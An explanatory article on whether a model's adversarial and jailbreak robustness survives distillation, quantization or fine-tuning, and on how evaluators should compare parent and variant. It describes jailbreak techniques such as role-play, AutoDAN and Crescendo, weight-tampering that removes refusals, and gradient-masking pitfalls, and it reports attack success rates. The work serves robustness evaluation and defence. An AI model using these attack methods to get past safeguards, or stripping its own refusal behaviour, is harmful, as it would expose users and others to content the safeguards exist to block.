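# Does adversarial robustness survive when a model is distilled, quantized or fine-tuned into a smaller variant?

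## Robustness and the ways a smaller model is made from a larger one

A model's adversarial robustness is how well it keeps its intended behaviour on inputs chosen to make it fail. The intended behaviour of an image classifier is to give the correct label, while that of a language model includes refusing to help with serious harm. Developers usually measure robustness on their main model, which is large and at full numerical precision, but much of what people run is a version derived from it that is smaller or cheaper to run. Developers make most of these versions by distillation, quantization or fine-tuning, often in combination. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one, quantization stores a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) at lower precision, and fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a narrower set of data. The tested model is the *parent*,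 and a model that developers make from it is a *variant*.

Suppose a company has spent two months repeatedly attacking its large model and fixing what broke, and now wants a version that fits on a phone. If the test results still hold for the smaller version, one round of testing can cover a whole family of models, but otherwise the company knows very little about the robustness of the model its customers will use.

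Small language models, typically under 5 billion parameters, now run on smartphones, in vehicles and on wearables, and distillation and quantization are among the techniques that make them fit (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026, *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*). A phone has little computing power to spare for the content filters that a cloud service can place around its model, and an offline model leaves no server log in which to trace misuse. The variant's own robustness therefore matters more than the parent's did. Yet according to *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for modified language models, evaluators often assess safety only on the original model, which can overstate how robust its safeguards are.

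### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed an image classifier's answer by shifting each pixel value by 0.007, which is about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record and too small for a person to notice.

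Researchers study adversarial robustness under a fixed threat model, which defines what the attacker may do. In the most common one, the attacker may add any perturbation δ to an input x, provided that the size of δ stays within a budget ε (epsilon). Size is usually measured with the max norm, and the limit is written ‖δ‖<sub>∞</sub> ≤ ε, which means that no pixel changes by more than ε. With a budget of 8/255, a pixel of brightness 100 out of 255 may end anywhere from 92 to 108. The other common choice, the ℓ<sub>2</sub> norm, limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly.

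Goodfellow and colleagues use simple arithmetic to argue why such small changes matter. A unit in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. With weights averaging 0.01 in size and ε = 0.007, the sum grows by about 10.5, though no pixel has visibly changed. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out.

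Adversarial training is the standard countermeasure. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as an attack nested inside ordinary training:

$$A_\theta(x,y)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big),\qquad \min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[A_\theta(x,y)\big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an input, y for its correct label and f<sub>θ</sub>(x + δ) for the model's answer to x with the perturbation δ added. The loss L grows as the model's answer gets worse. 𝒮 is the set of perturbations that the threat model allows, for instance every δ with ‖δ‖<sub>∞</sub> ≤ ε, and A<sub>θ</sub> is the loss under the worst of them. 𝔼 is the average over the data distribution 𝒟.

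The maximum in this formula is inside the average. This inner maximum represents the attack, which holds the weights fixed and looks for the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimum represents training, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that attack. In practice, projected gradient descent approximates the inner maximum. It starts at a point near x, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, moves the result back inside the budget if it has gone outside, and repeats. Because each round of training includes an attack on the current model, the method takes a lot of computation, so developers would like to do it once, on the parent, and pass the robustness on to smaller models.

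If the inner maximum, the highest loss that any permitted perturbation can cause, were small for an input, no permitted perturbation could fool the model on that input. Gradient methods find a perturbation with high loss but do not prove that no other is worse. Evaluators therefore report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under an attack of a specified type and strength.

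### Four kinds of robustness

The meaning of "robust" depends on what the attacker may change, and the pixel budget is one of several such settings. A variant can keep one kind of robustness while losing another.

If a driver-assistance system still reads a stop sign correctly after an attacker shifts each pixel of the image by up to 8/255, it is robust to small input perturbations for that image and that attack.

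A jailbreak is a text prompt that gets past a language model's safeguards and draws out harmful content. For example, a model may refuse a plain request for malicious code but comply when the same request is made inside a role-play. Jailbreaks have no equivalent of the pixel budget. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a critique of research on attacking language models, attribute this difference to what counts as failure. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog is not an attack on an image classifier, because the correct label changes too, so researchers had to require that the altered image stay close to the original. A harmful answer counts as a failure whatever the prompt looked like, so a jailbreak can use any text. Evaluators measure robustness to jailbreaks by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests or attack prompts that get a harmful answer.

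A third property is robustness to later changes in the weights. The attacker here has the most power, since someone who holds the model's files can alter both the prompt and the model. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) calls attacks that modify weights "tampering attacks". Hossain and colleagues also include changes to a model's internal representations, and they count accidental changes as well as malicious ones. For example, a clinic has tampered with a chat model by accident if it fine-tunes the model on appointment records and the model then answers requests it used to refuse. Rounding the weights to make the file smaller fits the same definition. A variant needs this kind of robustness first, because the parent's safeguards have to survive the making of the variant before anyone can attack the result with prompts.

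Certified robustness replaces the search for attacks with a proof. A classifier has it at an input if one can guarantee that its answer stays the same everywhere within some distance of that input, against every attack, including those nobody has invented. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain such guarantees by a vote. They add random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times, run the classifier on each noisy copy, and return the commonest answer. If the top class wins with probability at least p<sub>A</sub>, and every other class has probability at most p<sub>B</sub>, the vote cannot change within an ℓ<sub>2</sub> distance of

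$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. Take σ = 0.5, p<sub>A</sub> = 0.9 and p<sub>B</sub> = 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, and R is 0.64. The probabilities themselves come from sampling, so the guarantee holds with a stated high confidence. Language models have nothing comparable in general use, and Rando and colleagues see little hope of principled defences where no one can bound the attack or define harm formally.

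### Distillation

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave distillation its name and its usual form. A large model, the teacher, labels a set of inputs, and a smaller model, the student, learns to reproduce those labels. The teacher's labels are soft, which means they give a probability for every class, whereas an ordinary training label names only one, such as "car". The probabilities of the wrong classes also carry information. In the paper's example, a picture of a BMW has only a small chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot.

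A confident teacher pushes those informative probabilities so close to zero that they barely affect training. Temperature fixes this. A classifier first computes a raw score z<sub>i</sub> for each class, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities by

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At the normal temperature T = 1 the highest score dominates. Raising T flattens the distribution. Suppose the teacher's scores for the BMW picture are 8, 4 and 0:

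| Class | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 8 | 0.982 | 0.665 |
| Garbage truck | 4 | 0.018 | 0.245 |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.090 |

The student's training minimises its distance from these soft labels. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they part:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

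with p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's. Imagine a student that gives the car its 8 but has the other two scores the wrong way round, 0 for the truck and 4 for the carrot. Training on the bare label "car" would find nothing to choose between this student and its teacher, because both give the car a probability of 0.982. At T = 4 the KL divergence between them is 0.155, and training will push the student to correct the swap.

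The full loss usually mixes the two signals:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\alpha T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{T}(x)\,\|\,q_\theta^{T}(x)\big)+(1-\alpha)\,\ell\big(q_\theta(x),y\big)\right]$$

The superscript T marks probabilities at the raised temperature, θ is now the student's weights, ℓ is the ordinary loss on the true label, and α sets the balance between teacher and label. The factor T² compensates for the higher temperature, which shrinks the training signal from the soft labels by about that much. Once trained, the student runs at T = 1.

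For a language model, the "classes" are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and the loss applies at each position in a text. Many developers train the student on text the teacher generated, without using its probabilities. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher scores it.

This loss uses only ordinary inputs. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) note that classical distillation does not account for security and propose an adversarial form that trains the student to match the teacher while the student is under attack.

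### Quantization

Distillation trains a new network, while quantization keeps the old one and stores its parameters at lower precision to save memory. According to *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022), GPT-3's 175 billion parameters occupy 326 gigabytes at 16 bits each, more than any single processor of the time could hold. At 4 bits each, they would take about a quarter of the space.

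Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the method has to place those values well. It does so in two steps, scaling and rounding, which Elhoushi and Johnson (2025), in *any4*, set out in general form. In the symmetric version that *Variable Bit-width Quantization* (2026) uses, the scale for a group of weights at b bits is

$$s=\frac{\max|w_i|}{2^{b-1}-1}$$

and each weight becomes the nearest whole multiple of s. For 4 bits the denominator is 7. Take the weights 0.70, −0.31, 0.12 and −0.04. The largest is 0.70, so s = 0.10.

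| Original weight | Divided by s | Stored integer | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| −0.31 | −3.1 | −3 | −0.30 | +0.01 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| −0.04 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | +0.04 |

The file now holds four small integers and one scale, s. Each rounding error is at most half of s, but s depends on the largest weight in the group. If that weight had been 7.0, the scale would have been 1.0 and the other three weights would have rounded to zero. Implementations therefore give each short run of weights its own scale. Elhoushi and Johnson consider groups of 64 or 128 weights the best compromise for 4-bit storage. With groups of 128, the scale and an optional offset together add a quarter of a bit per weight.

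Rounding each weight to its nearest neighbour is the crudest option. GPTQ, the method of Frantar and colleagues, rounds weights in sequence and adjusts those still waiting so that they make up for the error so far. It works one layer at a time and seeks the rounded weights Ŵ that minimise

$$\|WX-\hat{W}X\|_2^2$$

where W holds the layer's original weights and X the signals that reach the layer when a small set of sample texts runs through the network. Both options are post-training quantization, which needs no retraining. Quantization-aware training instead simulates the rounding while the model is still learning, so that the weights can adapt to it.

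### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is usually used to specialise a model rather than shrink it, and it often comes before or after a shrinking step. Full fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and adjusts all of them to raise the probability of the desired outputs in a set of examples, such as articles paired with summaries. This produces a complete new set of weights for each task.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the cheaper route that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. It freezes each original weight matrix W<sub>0</sub> and learns only a correction, which it builds from two thin matrices:

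$$W=W_0+BA$$

If W<sub>0</sub> has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, which makes 65,536 numbers to train, or one for every 256 in the original. B starts at zero, so the variant starts out identical to the parent. After training, a developer can add BA to W<sub>0</sub> once, and the variant then runs as fast as the parent.

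A low-rank correction can still change the model substantially. The rank limits how many independent directions the correction can take, but not how far the weights move along them, and nothing in the method prevents the correction from altering whatever the parent uses to refuse a harmful request.

### Why robustness does not pass down automatically

Each of these processes optimizes an average over ordinary inputs. Distillation matches the teacher on a transfer set, and GPTQ matches each layer's output on sample texts. Fine-tuning fits the task examples without trying to match the parent, so any behaviour those examples leave out can drift. Adversarial robustness depends instead on the model's error on the worst input within the attacker's reach, and a low average error is weak evidence that this worst-case error is low. Even if a student agrees with its teacher on 999 of every 1,000 inputs,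 an attacker will search for the exception.

Goodfellow and colleagues made the same point about training in general, noting that the standard procedure does not require the learned function to resist adversarial examples, so developers have to add that requirement. They compared ordinary classifiers to a Potemkin village because the classifiers work well on typical inputs but can fail on others. The parent model's developers add the requirement through adversarial training or safety training, but developers who make a variant with the standard procedure omit it.

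With the four rounded weights above, the input (1, 1, 1, 1) produces 0.47 in the parent and 0.50 in the variant, a gap of 0.03. Flipping the third input to −1 lines the inputs up with the rounding errors and widens the gap to 0.07. In a layer of realistic size, with 4,096 inputs of plus or minus 1 and rounding errors of 0.02 with random signs, the typical gap is about 1.3 because the errors mostly cancel. An attacker who can move each input by only 8/255 can add another 2.6 by matching the direction of every move to the sign of the error. Close agreement on ordinary inputs therefore does not limit how much the two models can disagree on selected ones. This does not show that the variant is the weaker model, because the disagreement could also fall in its favour.

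Certificates are the one case where average agreement is enough, and the reason is instructive. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, start from the warning that a certificate may not hold once someone has quantized or pruned the network (pruning removes the least important weights). They then show how to repair it. Let ζ be an upper bound on how often parent and variant disagree on noisy copies of the input. The variant's certified radius is at least

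$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A-\zeta)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B+\zeta)\right)$$

provided that p<sub>A</sub> − ζ is still no smaller than p<sub>B</sub> + ζ. In the earlier example, a disagreement rate of 1% trims the radius from 0.64 to 0.61. An input on which the parent's vote was nearly tied, 0.51 against 0.49, loses its certificate entirely. The repair works because a smoothed classifier's answer *is* an average over noise, so an average disagreement rate captures everything that can go wrong with it. An ordinary classifier or chat model takes no such vote. For those, agreement on sampled inputs gives no guarantee about chosen ones.

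A student's small size also makes robustness harder to preserve. Mądry and colleagues argue that a robust classifier can need a much more complicated decision boundary than one that only separates ordinary examples, and that resisting strong attacks takes a considerably larger network than being accurate does. Hinton and colleagues note that a student typically cannot match its teacher's soft labels exactly, so it will differ from the teacher on some inputs. If the loss covers only ordinary inputs, training does not push the student to use its limited capacity on adversarial ones.

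A variant does not necessarily lose its parent's robustness. In distillation, a robust teacher's soft labels may pass on some of its robustness, and in quantization, rounding may leave most of the model's decisions unchanged. Developers can also restore robustness by attacking the variant during its own training. This robustness is trained in again rather than inherited from the parent, so each new variant needs extra training.

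## Measuring a variant's robustness against its parent's

To test whether a variant kept its parent's robustness, an evaluator has to attack both models and compare the results. But a variant may look robust only because the attack was too weak to find its failures, or because the variant was too limited to follow the attack. With only a few hundred prompts, chance can also create or hide a gap of several percentage points.

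### The threat model and the baselines

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) advises evaluators to start by writing down the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and to assume that the attacker knows how the model works. With a variant, the evaluator must also decide whether the attacker has access to the parent. If the parent's weights are public, an attacker can develop attacks on the parent and use them on the variant, so the evaluator should test these attacks too.

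Language models also need to be tested under the same conditions. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) treats an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on what counts as a harmful answer, which requests the attacker makes and how the system is configured. Comparing the success rate of a single attempt on one model with the best of many attempts on another is a mistake, like comparing three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Bias and noise can enter at every stage of a safety evaluation, according to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025), so any setting that differs between the two tests is a possible cause of a difference in the results. Parent and variant therefore need the same system prompt, sampling temperature and length limit. If the variant will ship with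 its own system prompt, it is worth testing it with that prompt too, since the test with the shared prompt shows only the effect of the changed weights, not how robust the model will be for customers.

The parent is the obvious baseline, but a comparison with the parent alone cannot show where the variant's robustness came from. Two more baselines help:

| Baseline | What the comparison with the variant shows |
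|---|---|
| The parent | How far the variant falls short of the model that developers tested |
| The student before distillation | What distillation added or removed |
| A same-size model trained robustly from scratch | Whether small size explains the shortfall, and whether using the parent was worthwhile |

Comparing a distilled model with the student before distillation matters most for language models, because developers often start from a small chat model that already refuses some requests. Wang and colleagues found that some distilled reasoning models were easier to jailbreak than the models they started from. Quantization and fine-tuning start from the parent, so they need no separate comparison.

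Goldblum and colleagues ran another control on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They distilled an ordinary, non-robust classifier into a small network, which labelled 93.5% of clean images correctly and none under attack. When they used an adversarially trained teacher instead, the same small network labelled 38.2% correctly under attack. The robustness must have come from the teacher, since distillation alone had produced none.

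### Equal effort

Using the same attack inputs on both models does not ensure equal effort and can bias the comparison. Suppose a company tests its variant with jailbreaks that it has already found and fixed in the parent. These will almost never succeed on the parent, because its developers trained against them, so the comparison favors the parent. The test is good for finding fixes that the variant has lost, but it reveals little about the variant's new weaknesses. Prompts optimized to break the current parent have the opposite bias and can make the variant look more robust than it is.

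Each model needs to be tested with attacks developed against it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 language-model defences this way and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

AutoAttack, a standard tool for image classifiers, makes it easier to attack the parent and the variant with equal effort. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced it. It combines four attacks with fixed settings, so an evaluator cannot tune them harder on one model than on the other. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. For example, if two attacks each fool a classifier on 50 of 100 images, its robust accuracy against both is 50% if those are the same images and zero if the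 two sets don't overlap.

The same attack settings can still work better on one model than on the other. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of attack steps and checking that success does not rise. If it rises on the variant but not on the parent, the attack on the variant needed more steps, and giving both models the same number was not a fair comparison. For language models, the evaluator can match the number of tries, the strength of any attacking model and the hours of human work, then extend this budget and check again whether success rises.

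### The retained fraction

A simple summary of the comparison is the retained fraction:

$$\text{retained fraction}=\frac{\text{variant's robust accuracy}}{\text{parent's robust accuracy}}$$

Both figures must come from the same test images under the same threat model. The fraction varies widely in the results of Goldblum and colleagues. In each case below, they used only clean images to distill an adversarially trained parent into MobileNetV2, a small network for mobile devices. They then ran a 20-step gradient attack.

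| Parent and dataset | Parent: clean / robust accuracy | Variant: clean / robust accuracy | Retained fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 76.5% / 44.5% | 76.9% / 38.2% | 86% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 84.4% / 45.8% | 92.5% / 5.5% | 12% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 59.9% / 28.4% | 25.5% / 1.3% | 5% |

Readers need the clean accuracies to interpret the retained fractions. The WideResNet variant on CIFAR-10 lost almost all its robustness while its clean accuracy rose by eight points, so someone running only ordinary tests would have judged it an improvement. The variant on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, misclassifies three quarters of its images even without an attack. Much of its shortfall is plain inaccuracy, and readers cannot tell this apart from a loss of robustness by looking at the retained fraction.

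A variant can retain a high fraction of its parent's robust accuracy without being robust. If the parent has 40% robust accuracy and the variant keeps 90% of it, the variant has 36%. A variant that keeps only 70% of a stronger parent's 60% has 42% and is the better model to ship. A high fraction also doesn't show that the variant inherited any robustness. With adversarial distillation, in which the student trains on adversarial examples, the variant of the same ResNet18 reached 50.2%, or 113% of its parent's robust accuracy, so at least some of its robustness must be new.

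For language models, it is better to report the parent's ASR, the variant's ASR and the difference between them than to apply the same formula to the share of attacks that fail. If ASR rises from 1% to 3%, that share falls from 99% to 97%, which gives a retained fraction of 98% even though three times as many attacks now succeed.

All these figures also depend on the attack. If the attack works badly on the variant for some technical reason, the retained fraction will be too high.

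### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when the loss has no useful slope for a gradient attack to follow, so the attack fails even though adversarial examples still exist. The best-known case arose from distillation.

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed "defensive distillation", which uses a student the same size as the teacher and aims for robustness rather than compression. Both networks train at a high temperature. On one network, attack success fell from 95% to less than 0.5%. Papernot and colleagues attributed the gain to gradients smaller by a factor of 10<sup>30</sup>.

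Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, worked out what had happened. To give confident answers despite the division by T during training, the network learns logits about T times larger. On a handwritten-digit task with T = 100, the average size of the logits grew from 5.8 to 482. Nothing divides them when the network runs at T = 1, so one class gets a probability of almost exactly 1 and the others almost exactly 0. The slope of probability p<sub>i</sub> with respect to logit z<sub>j</sub> is

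$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_j}=p_i\,(\mathbf{1}_{i=j}-p_j)$$

where **1**<sub>i=j</sub> is 1 if i and j are the same class and 0 otherwise. If every probability is 0 or 1, every one of these slopes is zero. For example, the car and garbage-truck logits of 8 and 4 from the previous section would become 800 and 400. The truck's probability would be about 10<sup>−174</sup>, which a computer using 32-bit numbers stores as zero.

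Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack with three small changes, one of which was to divide the logits by the temperature T again. Its success rate on the distilled network rose from 0.45% to 96.4%, with changes to fewer than 5% of the pixels. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time on an undistilled network, so the defence had added no security. In their follow-up, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they reached 100% with three new attacks and found that temperature had no effect on how much an image had to change before the network misclassified it.

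Ordinary distillation avoids this problem because the student matches a teacher trained at T = 1, so training does not push the student to inflate its logits. Quantization can cause masking in another way. If a variant rounds its internal signals as well as its weights, its output changes in steps, and the slope is zero almost everywhere. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gets around such steps by running the real network forward and using a smooth approximation only to compute the slope. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) could not take gradients through the integer arithmetic of their 4-bit language model, so they built the attack on a copy with identical weights in ordinary arithmetic, then tested the attack on the real model.

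Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences from one 2018 conference relied on masked gradients, and they broke six of those completely and one partially. They list five signs of the problem:

| Sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack does better than an iterative one | The iterative attack is stronger, so it has probably become stuck |
| An attack that sees only the model's outputs does better than one with full access | Full access includes everything the weaker attacker has |
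| An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images | Without a limit, an attacker can replace the image altogether |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none | A directed search should do at least as well |
| A larger budget does not raise success | The larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one did |

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds another warning sign, a large drop in accuracy when the evaluator switches from a reasonable one-step attack to a stronger one.

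Any of these signs is a reason to distrust the result, but a model that shows none of them may still be less robust than it appears. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) examines a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights and shows none of the five signs. In one test, the noise appeared to raise robust accuracy from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attack averaged the gradient over 25 samples of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.5%, lower than with no defence.

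An evaluator can also test a variant on adversarial examples built against its parent, since the parent is available and usually similar to the variant. Carlini and Wagner built adversarial examples on an undefended network, strengthened them until that network was very confident in the wrong answer, and found that they also fooled the defensively distilled network. If examples from the parent fool the variant more often than a direct attack does, the direct attack is not working properly.

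### When a model is too weak to follow the attack

A language model can also resist a jailbreak because it does not understand the prompt. Many jailbreaks are long or indirect, and a model has to understand them before it can produce the harmful answer. This is a particular risk when comparing a variant with its parent, since the variant is often less capable.

Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence. They tested 59 small chat models from 15 families, with 135 million to 5 billion parameters, and two larger models for comparison. They asked each model 70 harmful questions, five in each of 14 risk categories, both directly and using 11 kinds of jailbreak. They repeated every experiment five times and used a 13-billion-parameter classifier to decide which answers were harmful.

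Across the small models, size had almost no relation to average ASR. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.11 and not statistically significant. But the direction of the trend depended on the attack. Larger models tended to do worse on AutoDAN, which evolves long hand-written jailbreaks (0.44), and on SimpleAdaptive, which adds an optimized ending to an elaborate template (0.50). Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark of general knowledge, were much less likely to answer a plain harmful question (−0.71) but more likely to comply under Crescendo (0.54), which steers a harmless conversation towards the harmful request over several turns.

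Four of the models show what this does to a comparison:

| Model | ASR, plain question | ASR, AutoDAN | ASR, Crescendo | Average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM 2, 12B | 18.6% | 85.7% | 40.0% | 51.4% |
| StableLM 2, 1.6B | 75.7% | 65.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 27.1% | 10.0% | 48.6% | 39.3% |
| MobiLlama, 0.5B | 52.9% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 31.6% |

If tested only with AutoDAN, the smaller StableLM model would appear safer than the larger one, although it answers four times as many plain harmful questions. MobiLlama has the lowest average ASR in the table, but it answers more than half of the plain harmful questions, so when it doesn't answer the complicated versions, their harmfulness is unlikely to be the reason.

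To check this explanation, Wang and colleagues used another model to score how relevant each reply was to the harmful goal. The families that resisted complex attacks best had the lowest relevance scores, and their scores dropped the most between plain questions and jailbreaks. Low relevance alone is not decisive, since a polite refusal may also score low, but combined with a high ASR on plain questions it is good evidence of confusion.

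They also measured repetition in the answers that counted as successful attacks. In most of the weaker families, more than 40% of the text was repeated, compared with less than 5% in the two larger models. When asked for ways to hurt people, one model mostly repeated a single generic phrase. A weak model's ASR can therefore be too low because the model fails to follow an attack, or too high because a classifier marks its useless text as harmful.

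Quantization raises the same difficulty. Wang and colleagues found that it slightly lowered ASR and suggest that it may do so by suppressing noisy features, but the models may also have lost ability. In tests by Agnihotri and colleagues, quantizing one small model to 4 bits raised its share of incoherent replies from 3% to 42%.

An evaluator should always include plain harmful questions and sort failed attacks into refusals and muddled replies. Another useful control is to put a harmless task, such as writing a recipe, inside the same jailbreak wrapper. If the parent writes the recipe and the variant does not, the variant's low attack success rate (ASR) on that jailbreak is not evidence of robustness.

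### How many prompts the comparison needs

Suppose the parent gives harmful answers to 15 of 300 prompts and the variant to 24 of another 300. The ASRs are 5% and 8%, which looks like a clear decline. The usual test divides the difference by the amount that chance would typically produce. With a pooled rate of 6.5%,

$$z=\frac{0.08-0.05}{\sqrt{0.065\times 0.935\times\left(\frac{1}{300}+\frac{1}{300}\right)}}\approx 1.5$$

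By convention, a difference is statistically significant when z is beyond 1.96, so the difference between these two models is not significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to +7 points. The lack of significance is not evidence that the models are equally robust, because if the true rates were 5% and 8%, a test of this size would detect the difference only about a third of the time.

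To detect it 80% of the time (a power of 80%), each model needs

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[0.05\times0.95+0.08\times0.92\right]}{(0.08-0.05)^2}\approx 1{,}050$$

prompts. The difference is squared in the denominator, so halving the gap that one wants to detect roughly quadruples the number of prompts. With the 70 questions of Wang and colleagues, a single ASR of 40% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Repeating the questions five times reduces the randomness in the answers but does not turn 70 questions into 350.

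Using the same prompts for both models can help a lot. McNemar's test ignores the prompts on which the two models agree and looks only at the rest. If b prompts break only the variant and c break only the parent,

$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

The two cases below have the same ASRs of 5% and 8% on 300 shared prompts:

| | Break both | Break only the parent | Break only the variant | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
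| Same weaknesses | 14 | 1 | 10 | 2.7 |
| Different weaknesses | 1 | 14 | 23 | 1.5 |

In the "same weaknesses" case, the variant kept nearly all the parent's failures and added ten, which is hard to attribute to chance. An exact version of the test, which suits such small counts better, gives a p-value of 0.012. In the other case, pairing adds almost nothing. A variant made by light quantization will often share many of its parent's weaknesses, so pairing is likely to help there. The table is also worth reporting for its own sake, because the 14 prompts that break only the parent show that a variant can gain robustness on some prompts while losing it on others.

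These formulas assume that the prompts are independent. Three hundred prompts made by putting 30 questions into ten templates contain much less information than 300 unrelated ones.

### Zero successes and repeated tries

If none of 300 attacks succeeds, the true success rate p may still be above zero. The highest p that would produce no successes at least 5% of the time is about 1%, found by solving (1 − p)<sup>300</sup> = 0.05. Dividing 3 by the number of attacks approximates this limit.

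Even this bound covers only attacks like those in the test. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but an attacker searches for it deliberately.

Attackers can also try again. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

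$$1-(1-p)^k$$

An attack that succeeds on 1% of tries has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries. At a 3% success rate, the chance is about 78%. A two-point gap between parent and variant, which many tests would miss, therefore grows to nearly 40 points over 50 tries.

Assuming that tries are independent can greatly exaggerate how much the attack success rate (ASR) rises with repeated tries. Chouldechova and colleagues estimated a separate success rate for each of 100 harmful prompts and found that the rates varied. If one prompt in a hundred always works and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is 1% after one try and still 1% after 50. When success rates differ between prompts, applying the independence formula to the average rate always overestimates the ASR over repeated tries. The evaluator should therefore run the repeated tries on each prompt and report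 both the single-try ASR and the share of prompts on which the attack succeeded at least once.

### Errors by the judge

Tests of this size usually rely on a language model, the judge, to decide which answers are harmful. If the judge catches a share s of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, then

$$\text{measured ASR}=s\cdot\text{true ASR}+f\cdot(1-\text{true ASR})$$

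If the judge made errors at the same rates on parent and variant, the comparison would be only slightly distorted. But a variant often writes differently from its parent, so the error rates may differ. Suppose both models have a true attack success rate (ASR) of 5% and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers from each. If it wrongly flags 1% of the parent's harmless answers and 5% of the variant's, the measured ASRs are 5.5% and 9.3%. Testing more prompts would narrow the confidence intervals without removing this false difference.

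The errors can also hide a decline in robustness. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) found that changing the style of the answers could raise the share of harmful ones that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judge models and found that apologetic phrasing alone could shift their preferences about which answer was safer by up to 98%. A variant that has learned to apologise before complying might therefore get a better score than it deserves.

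The most direct evidence about attacks comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit that used 6,642 human-labelled answers from four models under five attacks. An automated judge had flagged all the answers as harmful, but the human labellers agreed in only 1,437 cases. On a balanced subset, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average, and their accuracy varied with the model and the attack. Because the sample left out the many plain refusals that a judge gets right, the result overstates how often judges err across a whole test, but the flagged answers are the ones that determine ASR. Including such refusals may partly explain why Wang and colleagues can cite 93% agreement with humans for their classifier.

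Trying each prompt repeatedly makes a false positive more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless answers, a model that never gives a harmful one will appear to fail on 22% of prompts after 50 tries each. The choice of judge can affect the measured result more than the choice of model. On one set of answers from a 4-bit model under attack, Agnihotri and colleagues measured a harmful-compliance rate of 46% with a trained judge and 80% with a simple search for refusal phrases.

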